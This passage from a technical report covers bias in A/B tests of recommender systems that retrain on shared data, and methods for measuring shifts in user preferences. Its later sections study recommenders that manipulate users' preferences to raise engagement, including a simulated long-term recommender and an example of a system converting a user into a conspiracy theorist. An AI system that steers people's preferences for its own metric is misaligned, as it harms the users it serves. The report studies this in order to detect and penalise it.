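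| **What data can identify** | Whether the current model is stable. Successive models also give the total feedback if the signal is constant, and randomised predictions give their effect on outcomes | Direct and equilibrium effects, given a suitable instrument or enough experiments |
| **What they leave out** | Whether preferences or only behaviour changed, changes in individuals that cancel out, and any harm that the loss does not measure | How the model is fitted, errors from finite samples, and which model is best, unless the analyst adds them |

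## Running experiments on a system that keeps learning

Platforms get much of their evidence about new models from *A/B tests*, which randomly assign users to the current system (the control group) or a changed one (the treatment group) and compare their outcomes. The standard analysis assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which group other users are in. It fails if the platform keeps retraining its models on everyone's data, because each group's clicks then change what the other group sees. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

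### What a shared-data test measures

In the running example, exposure has so far responded to each user's own preference. Each treated user then goes through the whole loop alone, and an A/B test of the push gives the equilibrium effect, 0.625. Suppose instead that the model can't tell users apart and responds to P̄, the average preference of everyone on the platform:

P = aE + U_P

E = bP̄ + cZ + U_E

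The noise terms average zero. With a push of one unit, average exposure is bP̄ + c in the treatment group and bP̄ in the control group. The difference in preference is therefore

a(bP̄ + c) − abP̄ = ac = 0.4

The feedback raises exposure equally in both groups, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and the test measures only the direct effect. If the platform gave everyone the push, the average would satisfy P̄ = a(bP̄ + c), which gives P̄ = ac/(1 − ab) = 0.625. Without the push, P̄ is 0. The test therefore misses 0.225 of the 0.625 effect of full deployment, or 36 percent.

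If each group trains its own model, the treatment group's average satisfies P̄_T = a(bP̄_T + c), so it is 0.625. The control group's average satisfies P̄_C = abP̄_C, so it is 0. The difference is 0.625, the same as under full deployment.

Treating more users doesn't fix the shared-data test. If a share ρ of users receives the push, preference rises by 0.225ρ in the control group and by 0.4 + 0.225ρ in the treatment group, so the difference is 0.4 whatever the value of ρ. Treating 1 percent of users barely changes the model, and although treating 50 percent does change it, the control group receives the same feedback. Real recommenders use both a user's own history and patterns learned from everyone, so they fall between the individual and shared-data cases. If exposure responds half to the user's own preference and half to the average, the test gives 0.49.

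The shared-data test can also overestimate the effect. If b = −0.9, it still gives 0.4, but full deployment would raise preference by only 0.294.

### When shared data reverse a comparison

Sharing training data can do more damage when the two algorithms produce data of different quality. Suppose an old algorithm shows only proven videos, while a new one also tries unfamiliar ones. Before any training, the old one scores 11 on engagement and the new one 10, because some of the unfamiliar videos do poorly. Training on the new algorithm's data adds 3 points to either algorithm's score, and training on the old one's data adds 1. If each were deployed alone and trained on its own data, the new algorithm would score 13 and the old one 12. In a test that gives each algorithm half the users and trains both on the pooled data, both gain 2 points, so the old algorithm wins by 13 to 12.

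*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves when such reversals happen for *bandit algorithms*, which repeatedly choose between options of unknown quality and learn from the results. Its example is a website that recommends cleaning companies and records customers' ratings. A *greedy* algorithm always recommends the company with the best average rating so far. On its own, it can abandon the best company after a few unlucky ratings, so its expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its expected loss stays below a constant, because the losses from trying bad companies fall on the other algorithm. The exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing, though perhaps only logarithmically. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it performs much worse than the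 exploring algorithm when each runs alone.

A shared-data test ranks two algorithms correctly, on average, if the worse one is worse because it explores too much. Such an algorithm keeps trying bad options whatever data it receives, so sharing data doesn't hide the fault. The proofs cover a few standard algorithms and assume that the quality of each option is fixed, so they don't cover recommendations that change what users like.

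Platforms often launch a change by gradually giving it more traffic, and Li and colleagues also propose using this increase to check the test's result. If the average outcome across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In the example above, raising the old algorithm's share from 50 to 90 percent lowers the overall average from 12.5 to 12.1, because the pool contains less of the useful data. A seasonal fall in engagement would look the same, so the platform should repeat the comparison or reverse the change in traffic before acting on the drop.

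*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines *algorithm adaptation bias* as the effect measured in a partial rollout minus the effect of full deployment. In the running example with a pooled average, this bias is 0.4 − 0.625 = −0.225. Shared training data are one cause, but the model leaves out others. For example, creators have little reason to adapt their work to an algorithm that serves 1 percent of viewers, and a multiplayer game may need more players than the treatment group contains.

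Zheng and Zhao's evidence comes from Roblox, the gaming platform where both work. A redesigned thumbnail had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but analyses after each launch found gains, perhaps because creators had updated their images. Changes to ranking also showed larger gains after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and don't explain how they measured the later gains, so the evidence is only suggestive. They expect the bias usually to favour the existing system. It would favour the new system if that were a greedy algorithm that learned from the existing system's exploration.

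They suggest comparing the estimated effect at several traffic levels. In the running example this would not help, because the difference between the groups is 0.4 at every level. The control group's average is more informative, because it rises by 0.0225 when 10 percent of users receive the push and by 0.1125 when 50 percent do. Extrapolating this linear trend to 100 percent gives the missing 0.225, provided nothing else changed preferences between the stages.

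### Separating the data and the content

A *data-diverted* test trains each group's model only on that group's data. It is meant to estimate the effect of full deployment, but each model has less to learn from. In the example of the two algorithms, if half the data bring half the benefit, both algorithms score 11.5 and the test shows a tie. Brennan and colleagues warn that the loss from training on less data can be especially uneven if the groups differ in size. A platform can avoid this unevenness by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving all other users out of the analysis. Data-diverted tests also take considerable engineering work, since each one needs its own datasets and models, and large platforms run many tests at once.

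In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a data-diverted test on a large short-video platform. One group's ranker explored videos whose appeal was uncertain, while the other's did not. They trained a model on each group's data, then served both models through the same non-exploring system, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on exploratory data produced higher user satisfaction, and its advantage was still growing after three months.

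*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of advertising models in which separating the data removed little of the error. The reference model first received all the traffic for two days, so that it trained only on its own data. Its cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for a model trained on pooled data and 10.74 for one trained on separated data. Two intermediate models, which discarded the other algorithm's records only where the two algorithms would have acted very differently, came closer to the reference, at 20.02 and 24.94. But the test covered one advertiser, the final comparison lasted three days, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so this ranking of the methods could be due to chance.

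Even when each group's algorithm is trained separately, both groups share one catalogue. If the new algorithm makes an unknown video popular, the control group may see it too. A *user-corpus co-diverted* test therefore assigns the videos to groups as well, and users see only their own group's videos. Su and colleagues gave each group 5 percent of users and 5 percent of videos, so the ratio of users to videos was the same as under full deployment. They often keep all of a creator's videos in one group.

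The treatment reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost access to those slots and had to compete normally. The number of videos that then gained more than 100 further positive responses within a week rose by 119 percent, and the number that gained more than 1,000 rose by 59 percent. An ordinary test can't detect this effect because both groups draw on the same catalogue.

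The main weakness of this design is the small catalogue. When Su and colleagues hid random parts of the catalogue from users, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over four weeks. A co-diverted test will therefore be biased if having fewer videos to choose from reduces one algorithm's performance more than the other's.

### Keeping similar users together

A *clustered* test keeps the shared model but assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to treatment or control. Recommendations in Brazil probably depend mostly on data from users there, so most of the feedback stays within the country. Suppose exposure depends 80 percent on a country's own average preference and 20 percent on the platform's. The estimated effect of the push is then 0.56, much closer to 0.625 than the ordinary test's 0.4. Engineers don't need to train a second model, but the estimate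 is less precise because there are far fewer countries than users. Clustering fails if users in different clusters watch mostly the same content.

Brennan and colleagues used a clustered test to look for interference on a production recommender with millions of users. In this 25 percent test, the treatment boosted recently published content in some countries. They measured how much each country's users had engaged, before the test, with the same content as users in treated countries. Among control countries, where the algorithm had not changed, viewing of recent content rose more in those with greater overlap. Among treated countries, the relationship was close to zero.

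One would expect this if the shared model learned from treated users' responses which new videos were appealing, then showed those videos to similar users elsewhere. The researchers didn't assign the overlap at random, and they acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous causal evidence. Countries with similar tastes could have responded to the same worldwide hits, although treated countries should then show a similar pattern. The study makes a good case that interference occurs on real platforms, but it doesn't estimate how much it distorts a typical test.

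The researchers also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, shared data exaggerated an algorithm's *take-up rate*, how often users chose to interact with items, nearly tenfold. Data-diverted, co-diverted and clustered tests all reduced this bias. In the main setting, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. However, the first two methods could create a new bias in the opposite direction, which clustering did not.

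### Switching everyone at once

A *switchback* test gives every user the same version at any one time and alternates between versions. It estimates the effect of full deployment if each period is long enough for the loop to settle. Suppose the running example updates in rounds and the platform switches the push on or off every four rounds. The difference in average preference between the two kinds of period is 0.46, but this estimate is distorted by after-effects from the previous period. Discarding the first two rounds of every period raises the estimate to 0.59.

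*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses this remedy for systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. The error of a standard switchback test shrinks with the cube root of its length, so halving the error requires a test eight times as long. If the discarded periods are chosen well, the test needs to be only slightly more than four times as long.

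But discarding a few rounds does not help if tastes change slowly. In the earlier version of the example where preference closes 2 percent of its gap each day, weekly switching gives an estimate of 0.004, less than 1 percent of the eventual effect. *Carryover*, the influence of one period on the next, also passes through the model, which has trained on data from earlier periods. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution when carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system is changing rapidly, and a large recommender may meet all three conditions.

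Precision is another problem, because it depends on the number of switches rather than the number of users. A platform also has to briefly expose a large share of its traffic to an unproven algorithm. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of preliminary tests to find out how long carryover lasts.

### Long-running hold-outs

In a *hold-out*, the platform launches a change but keeps a small random group on the old version for months or years to measure effects that take a long time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook hold-out group whose ranking used fewer measures of content quality. These users saw about 0.4 percent more content after one month, but after two years they were less active overall than other users.

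A hold-out doesn't remove interference. If the shared model responds to the pooled average in the running example, giving 99 percent of users the push still produces a difference of 0.4, however long the test lasts. To estimate the effect of full deployment, the platform would have to train a separate model for the hold-out group, which might be too small for training a good one. The platform must also maintain the old version and possibly give some users a worse service for years. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that WeChat's search service ran only two long tests of single changes during the study period because such tests are expensive.

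### Weighting the shared data

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes training a model for each group on all the data, weighted to resemble what that group alone would have produced. Suppose half the users are treated, and the treatment shows 60 long videos for every 40 short ones, while the control algorithm does the reverse. The pool then contains equal numbers of each. A record of a long video has a 60 percent chance of coming from the treatment group. Dividing that by the group's 50 percent share of users gives the record a weight of 1.2 in the treatment model, and a short video gets 0.8. The weighted pool is then 60 percent long videos, the same share that the treatment shows. In practice, a separate model has to estimate these probabilities.

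The table shows Si's results from simulated tests with 1.28 million users each. The outcome is the share of recommended videos that are short. The last column comes from tests of two identical algorithms, in which a correct method would find a significant difference 5 percent of the time.

| Training data | Bias, half of users treated | Bias, 20% treated | Standard deviation across tests, half treated | False positives |
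|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 4% |
| None (models frozen) | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Separate | −0.003 | −0.019 | 0.015 | 94% |
| Weighted | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 45% |

Weighting had the least bias, but its false-positive rate was nine times too high. Separate training was even less reliable. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.001, but the estimates varied by 0.015. The formula treats users as independent, but everyone in a group shares one model, so its errors affect them all.

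The weights in this example are also based on the assumption that treated and control users would respond the same way to the same video. This assumption is false if months of cooking videos have changed the treated users' tastes. Si notes that the weights can then account for the response as well as the video.

### How long to run the test

A data-diverted model is initially trained on data from before the test. If it trains on the last 28 days of data, only a quarter of that data comes from its own group after a week. The test should therefore run until the old data have left the training window, and then for several more rounds of retraining (about three at the running example's loop gain).

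Users may adapt much more slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 experts at a workshop, mostly from online platforms, where tests typically last three days to three months. On social media, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If half of the remaining effect arrives each month, a two-week test would capture 29 percent of the full effect and a three-month test 88 percent.

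The workshop participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with decisions based on two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. This is good evidence that short tests are often enough for ordinary product decisions. But both decisions come from the same test, so they could agree and still be wrong about full deployment. The participants also named exceptions, including changes to content quality. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the hold-out group's.

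An effect can also shrink as users get used to a change. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, distinguish *novelty*, an initial interest that fades, from *primacy*, engagement that grows as people adopt a feature. To separate adaptation from seasonal changes, a platform can give the new version to a second random group late in the test. In any week after that, both groups face the same season and the same model, but the first has used the new version for longer.

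### Following users after the treatment ends

Measuring users only during a treatment can't show whether the effects last. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on Spotify, found large effects on which podcasts people followed, but these shrank quickly after the treatment ended, and some disappeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), an experiment with sleep-reminder videos, also tracked app use after the experimental week.

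During the follow-up, a feed that still responds to what each person watched during the treatment can prolong the effect. In the example with slow tastes, 68 percent of the difference in preference remains after 30 days with a responsive feed, compared with 55 percent if both groups receive an identical feed. The identical feed gives a better measure of how long the change in users themselves lasts.

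*Attrition*, the loss of users during a study, can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half the users like cooking videos (+1), half dislike them (−1), and the treatment shows more cooking videos but changes nobody's preference. If the extra videos drive away a fifth of the treated users who dislike cooking videos, the average preference among those who remain is 0.11, compared with 0 in the control group. The treatment model may then make the problem worse, because it trains on the users who stayed and so shows even more cooking videos.

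For watch time, the analyst can include everyone assigned and count those who left as zero. Preference has no such natural value, so the platform should try to survey the people who left. Otherwise, it can calculate a range. In this example, a tenth of the treated group is missing, and assigning all of them the lowest or the highest possible preference puts the group's average between 0 and 0.2, which includes the true effect of zero.

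### Choices to fix before launch

Analysts should write down these choices before seeing any results:

- **The target effect.** State whether the decision depends on the effect under the current shared model or under full deployment, and choose the design accordingly.
- **Changes during the test.** List which models will retrain, on whose data and how often. Decide whether engineers may alter either version, since a long test can otherwise end up comparing two systems that nobody planned to compare.
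- **The error estimate.** Run the same design with identical algorithms first. If it finds too many differences, base the standard error on the variation between these runs.
- **The reading date and decision rule.** Choose one main outcome, the smallest effect worth acting on and the date of the decision. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant would inflate the false-positive rate.
- **The follow-up.** Set its length and the feed that both groups will receive. Decide whether to reset follows, watch history and saved notes.
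- **Users who leave.** Define what counts as leaving, how to contact these people and how to treat their missing outcomes.

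## Measuring a change in preferences rather than in behaviour

A platform can run any of these experiments correctly and still not learn whether its users' preferences changed, because logs do not contain preferences. An analyst has to choose an observable proxy for them, and that choice affects which changes a study can detect.

### What to use as the preference

Comparing people's choices from a fixed menu comes closest to the definition of a preference shift. The platform offers the same videos in the same layout before and after a period of exposure, and compares what people pick. But a menu of, say, twenty videos covers little of what a person might like. Choices also don't always reflect preferences, since someone may pick a cooking video out of habit and wish afterwards that they hadn't.

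Ratings record how much people say they liked something, which helps to separate enjoyment from habit, but they depend on more than taste. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal graph in which a rating depends on the user's unobserved initial preference, their history with the system, and possibly other users' ratings. For example, someone who would have given a film 6 may give it 8 after seeing that everyone else gave it 9.

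A person's *considered judgements* are the preferences they endorse on reflection, such as wanting fewer cooking videos and more chess videos in their feed. Asking people for these judgements can reveal regret, which clicks cannot. However, people may report what they think they ought to want, and many have no settled opinion about their mix of videos.

A *latent parameter* is a number that a statistical model infers from clicks. It is easy to obtain for every user, but it also reflects any cause of clicking that the model leaves out, such as a video's position on the page. Some researchers instead track the mix of things people consume, without such a model. *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a recommender for users with changing tastes, measures "preference drift" partly by how much the mix of categories a user engages with differs between adjacent periods. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,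 which in bits runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The viewer in the first section, whose tastes were constant, watched 48 cooking clips and 12 chess clips in one week, then 60 cooking clips and no chess clips in the next. Their drift would be 0.11.

This may not matter for predicting the next click, but fixed menus and considered judgements are better for detecting a preference shift because the analyst can hold the conditions constant.

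### Three explanations of a lasting rise in consumption

Suppose a platform promotes cooking videos to some users for a month, and those users still watch more of them half a year later. The system may have learned about a taste they already had. The users may have discovered a taste they didn't know they had. Or the videos may have changed what the users like.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives the first explanation for a surprising result. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the boost ended. According to the researchers, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them such videos, so it received few responses that could correct the mistake.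 The campaign produced those responses, and the updated system kept showing related videos.

The researchers support this with logs of what the feeds contained, how users responded and which users changed most. The logs are good evidence that the system learned something, but they don't rule out that a week of celebrity videos also made some people keener on celebrities.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model the second explanation in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. A consumer's true tastes never change, but she doesn't know them. She estimates them by least squares from how much she enjoyed everything she has consumed, so what she learns depends on the combinations a provider offers her.

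For example, suppose a comedian adds 2 to a viewer's enjoyment of a video and cooking adds 0. She has seen one video with the comedian, one about cooking and one with both. Her moods happened to affect her enjoyment in a way that led her to estimate that each feature adds 0.5. She now watches another video with both, and her enjoyment is 2 when she expected 1. She can't tell which feature caused the extra enjoyment, so both estimates rise to 0.7, which moves her estimate for cooking further from the true value of 0. If she had instead watched a cooking video without the comedian, her estimate for cooking would have fallen to 0.3 and her estimate for the comedian would have risen to 0.6.

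Della Lena and colleagues show that a consumer learns most when a provider offers her one good at a time. A provider who knows her errors can choose bundles in which those errors cancel out, so nothing surprises her and she learns nothing. Even a provider who knows nothing about her tastes can slow her learning by repeating the combinations that dominate her past consumption, as a recommender biased towards popular items tends to do.

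Discovering a preference and changing one both count as preference shifts, since both alter what a person would pick from a fixed set of options. If the system has only learned more about the person, the person's picks stay the same. The table gives the expected results for clear cases.

| Test | The system learned | The user discovered | The taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same menu before and after | Same choices | More cooking | More cooking |
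| Delete what the system stored about the user | Extra viewing disappears until the system relearns | Some extra viewing remains, through search | Some extra viewing remains, through search |
| Give the comparison group a short, varied sample of cooking videos | There was no gap on the menu | Comparison group catches up | Comparison group stays behind |

The last test is the weakest. People can be slow to discover their tastes when their experiences are noisy or always come in the same combinations, so a comparison group that hasn't caught up after five videos might catch up after fifty. The discovery model is hard to rule out because nobody can observe the fixed true tastes it assumes.

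### Exposure, acceptance and random slots

An analyst who has only a log can start by splitting the rise into parts. Suppose that 10 of every 100 videos in a user's feed are about cooking and the user plays half of them, which gives 5 plays. Later, 15 of every 100 are about cooking and the user plays 52 percent, which gives 7.8. The extra 2.8 plays consist of:

- 2.5 from exposure (5 more videos at the old rate of 50 percent)
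- 0.2 from acceptance (the original 10 videos at a rate 2 percentage points higher)
- 0.1 from both together (5 more videos times 2 percentage points)

Exposure alone accounts for 89 percent of the rise. The increase in acceptance may have come from the recommender getting better at choosing cooking videos, rather than from a change in the user's taste. Suppose the user always plays 70 percent of the baking videos they are shown and 30 percent of the grilling videos. If the feed contains equal numbers of each, acceptance is 50 percent. If the recommender learns to make 55 percent of its cooking videos about baking, acceptance rises to 52 percent, even though the user hasn't changed. Acceptance can also fall while a taste grows, if the platform shows so many cooking videos that it has to use worse ones.

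The platform can correct this by filling a small share of the feed with videos drawn at random from a fixed pool. If half the pool is baking and half is grilling, the user in this example plays 50 percent of these videos on both dates. A change in the rate can no longer come from better selection. These *probe slots* should draw from the same pool throughout the study, or from pools that the analyst has matched for quality.

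In a similar experiment, Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds for two weeks without telling users, and recorded twelve kinds of response, including clicks and viewing time (*KuaiRand*, 2022). Zhang, Lu and colleagues used these data in *When Category Means Move* (2026) to check how misleading ordinary logs can be. Comparing the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both kinds of slot, they found that users watched an average of 34 percent of a video's length in ordinary slots and 13 percent in randomly filled ones.

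They then divided the gap within each of 38 categories, using a symmetric version of the calculation above. About 27 percent of the average gap came from the recommender showing some videos more often than others. The other 73 percent came from people watching different amounts of the same video, probably because the recommender showed it to more suitable viewers at more suitable moments. Comparing acceptance video by video would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. The ranking of categories was more reliable than their levels, and seven of the top ten were the same in both kinds of slot.

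A platform might want to use probe slots only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues measured each category's gap in late April and used it to correct the ordinary logs from early May. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they used a single correction for all categories. This result is encouraging for a dashboard, but reusing an old correction is risky when measuring preferences over a year. If the recommender improves in the meantime, the gap widens, and the old correction makes the improvement look like a change in taste.

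Probe slots also need a lot of data. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent requires about 9,800 random showings of cooking videos in each period, even if the responses are independent. The method can therefore detect an average shift across many users but seldom a shift in one person. Responses can also depend on the rest of the feed, since someone who has just watched six cooking videos may skip a seventh. Treated and comparison users should therefore have the same surrounding feed during the measurement.

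### Putting the measurements together

To find out whether a year of cooking videos changes users' tastes, a platform should measure those tastes at the start rather than ask people afterwards what they used to like, because they may not remember accurately. In the experiment reported in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), participants answered questions about comics they had read within the past half hour. About 90 percent of the time, they recognised comics they had read. They correctly recalled whether they had rated a comic 5 or higher out of 9 only 58 to 77 percent of the time, depending on how the comics had been chosen.

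Each fixed-menu test should present real choices, with users watching the videos they pick. Because familiar videos are less attractive, the platform can prepare two matched menus and randomise which one each user gets first. If the share of choices going to cooking videos rises from 30 to 38 percent among treated users and from 30 to 33 percent in a randomised comparison group, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

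The baseline survey may draw attention to cooking. The platform can check for this by skipping that survey for a random half of each group and comparing the two halves' final results. It should then repeat the menu and the survey weeks after the extra exposure ends, with both groups on the same feed.

A user may also come to interpret a survey question differently. Suppose a user rates their liking for cooking videos 6 out of 9 both before and after the year. Each time, they also rate how much a fictional person likes cooking videos, given that this person watches two a week and enjoys most of them. If the fictional person's rating falls from 6 to 5, the user's standard for "liking cooking videos" has probably risen, so their own liking has probably increased even though they still rate it 6. Direct comparisons, such as whether the user would rather watch cooking or chess, are less sensitive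 to this problem. Analysts should still check that the words refer to the same thing both times, because "cooking videos" may mean recipes at the start of the year and restaurant disasters at the end.

### Two experiments with randomised exposure

The comics experiment tested whether preferences stay fixed during a sequence of recommendations, an assumption built into many recommendation algorithms. Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and asked people to rate each comic after reading it. The 40 people in one group cycled through the series one comic at a time, while the 38 in the other read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If enjoyment did not depend on what people had read before, the two groups' average ratings should have matched.

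Ratings for three of the five comic series were higher in the cycling group. The difference was 0.57 points for the liberal political comics (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.84), 0.45 for the conservative political comics and 0.29 for the family comics. People who read comics less than daily gave higher ratings when the series alternated, while daily readers preferred to read each series in one run.

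The intervals come from resampling individual ratings as if they were independent, but one person's ratings tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, especially for the subgroups of 16 to 23 people. The experiment also provides little evidence about lasting change, because the session took less than half an hour. Boredom could explain much of the result. Participants rated each comic in different circumstances, since some had just read nine of the same kind, so the differences in their ratings do not meet the definition of a preference shift. Giving everyone the same new comics the next day could have tested for one.

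*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. In each group, the recommendations included more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of others. The researchers measured how viewing shifted when titles became less prominent. If some crime dramas lose 100 viewings and a comedy gains 15, for example, the comedy's *diversion ratio* is 0.15.

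They used these ratios to check a model of viewing fitted to data from about two million users, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. The model compares the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. It divides the difference into three parts:

- **Selection, 51.3 percent.** The users who received the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway.
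- **Exposure, 6.8 percent.** A recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch.
- **Targeting, 41.9 percent.** The recommendation has a larger effect on the users Netflix chose than it would on average users.

This is strong evidence of how recommendations affect viewing, but none of the three parts is a change in taste. The model estimates each user's preferences from their viewing history. If a recommendation leads someone to watch a dating show, their estimated preferences may move towards dating shows, whether they already knew they liked such shows, discovered that they did, or acquired the taste by watching. Zielnicki and colleagues also decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. The same lottery could have measured preference shifts if all eight groups had chosen from an identical menu after the five weeks.

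### Estimating a shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to identify harmful preference shifts before a recommender causes them. Their method estimates the shift from old logs, compares it with a reference, and trains the recommender to avoid any shift beyond that reference.

Like Dean and Morgenstern, they represent preferences and items as vectors, u and x, and the user's engagement with an item as the inner product x·u. A neural network predicts the user's next preferences from the lists of items the user saw and the choices they made. The log does not record preferences, so the researchers assume a *choice model*, a formula for the probability that a user with given preferences picks each item on a list. They train the network so that its predicted preferences, put through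 this formula, match the choices users made.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it produce a list for a simulated user, draw a choice, add both to the history and repeat. They do the same for a reference, which can be either the user's initial preferences or the preferences the user would develop with a random feed. They call the second reference *natural preference shifts*. The excess at each step is

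x·u(new recommender) − x·u(reference)

where x is the item the user picked under the new recommender. Suppose a user's liking for cooking videos starts at 0.5 and would rise to 0.6 with a random feed and 0.9 with the new recommender. Each cooking video the user then picks has an excess of 0.4 over the initial preference and 0.3 over the random-feed preference.

The penalised recommender maximises the sum of an item's value under the current preferences and under each of the two reference sets. With equal weights, this is the same as maximising engagement minus a third of each excess. The recommender therefore gains less from making users like something they would not otherwise have liked.

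Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users tended to adopt preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. The simulation made users more predictable near two of these directions, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving their preferences there. The table shows average totals over each user's simulated sequence of choices. The short-term recommenders optimise only for the next choice, and the long-term ones use reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

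| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-term, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, which a commercial platform might not accept. Training on the three values unsurprisingly raised their total, so the more informative result is that the penalty kept users' true preferences visibly closer to the references.

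These figures come from recommenders that trained on the true simulated users, which no real platform could do. When they trained on the network's imitation of users instead, the penalised long-term recommender still did far better than the unpenalised one on both references. But the network overestimated the recommender for which a warning mattered most. It valued the items chosen by the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table at 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying that one is safe.

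The choice model is the weakest part of the method for real data. If its formula omits position, the network's estimates of preference will include the effect of position. In one test, the method worked nearly as well with a wrong formula as with the correct one. Larger errors in the formula made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform could detect. But two formulas can predict choices equally well and imply different preferences. Fixed-menu tests with some real users would help to choose between them.

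Old logs also come from people whom earlier recommenders have already influenced. The researchers suggest inferring a user's initial preferences from later choices, then simulating what would have happened if a different system had been used from the start.

### Whether any reference is neutral

Carroll and colleagues use a random feed as a rough substitute for letting a person look through everything and decide for themselves. "Natural" is a questionable name for the resulting preferences, because nobody's tastes develop in a random feed. A random feed removes the recommender's influence over what appears, but it still depends on the catalogue, which creators may have filled with whatever the previous recommender rewarded.

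A reference feed can differ from a normal feed in unintended ways. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) compared users who had the usual personalised feed with a treatment group whose feed used randomly drawn preference weights. These weights didn't resemble those of real users, so the treatment group saw posts that were less popular. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from popularity as well as from the loss of personalisation. Using people's initial preferences as the reference avoids this problem but treats all growth as suspect, including a beginner's growing interest in chess.

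One reply is that measurement doesn't require a neutral reference. Researchers can compare two feeds and report that one leads to 5 percentage points more cooking choices than the other, without deciding which feed is more natural. They can also use several references. If a recommender moves tastes far from where they started and from where either a random or a chronological feed would have taken them, the choice of reference matters little. If the results differ between references, the researchers should report all of them.

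Deciding whether a shift in preferences is bad is harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and finds faults in all of them. One objective judges a system by the preferences people would have had without it. This does not reward the system for helping people improve on those preferences, and it can still permit harm, as when a system encourages a man to pursue his ambition of becoming a poet and he then hates being one. If all influence is forbidden, the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples is to do nothing.

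Asking people how they feel at the time doesn't solve the problem. In another example, Bob values conspiracy videos at −100 before he becomes a conspiracy theorist and at +100 afterwards. Over three videos, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him.

The paper proposes instead accepting a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the user could come to have. Bob's videos fail this test. A chess course passes if the user would approve of it both as a beginner and later as an enthusiast. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are legitimate, but it often permits nothing except inaction, and it still requires a definition of inaction.

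Carroll and colleagues also suggest modelling *meta-preferences*, preferences about how one's own preferences change. Researchers could ask people at baseline whether they would be happy to become keener on cooking, and ask afterwards whether they are glad that they did. If Bob says no before and yes after, the researchers have measured a shift in his preferences and a disagreement between his two answers about whether the shift was welcome. The platform then needs a further principle to decide which answer counts.

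## Field evidence on recommender systems and feeds

Most field experiments on feeds have studied politics. They usually ask everyone the same survey questions, regardless of what their feed showed them. Surveys come closer to detecting a preference shift than click counts do, although answers can also change because people have learned new facts. Other experiments have measured only what people watched and what the system showed them afterwards.

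### Switching X's algorithm on and off

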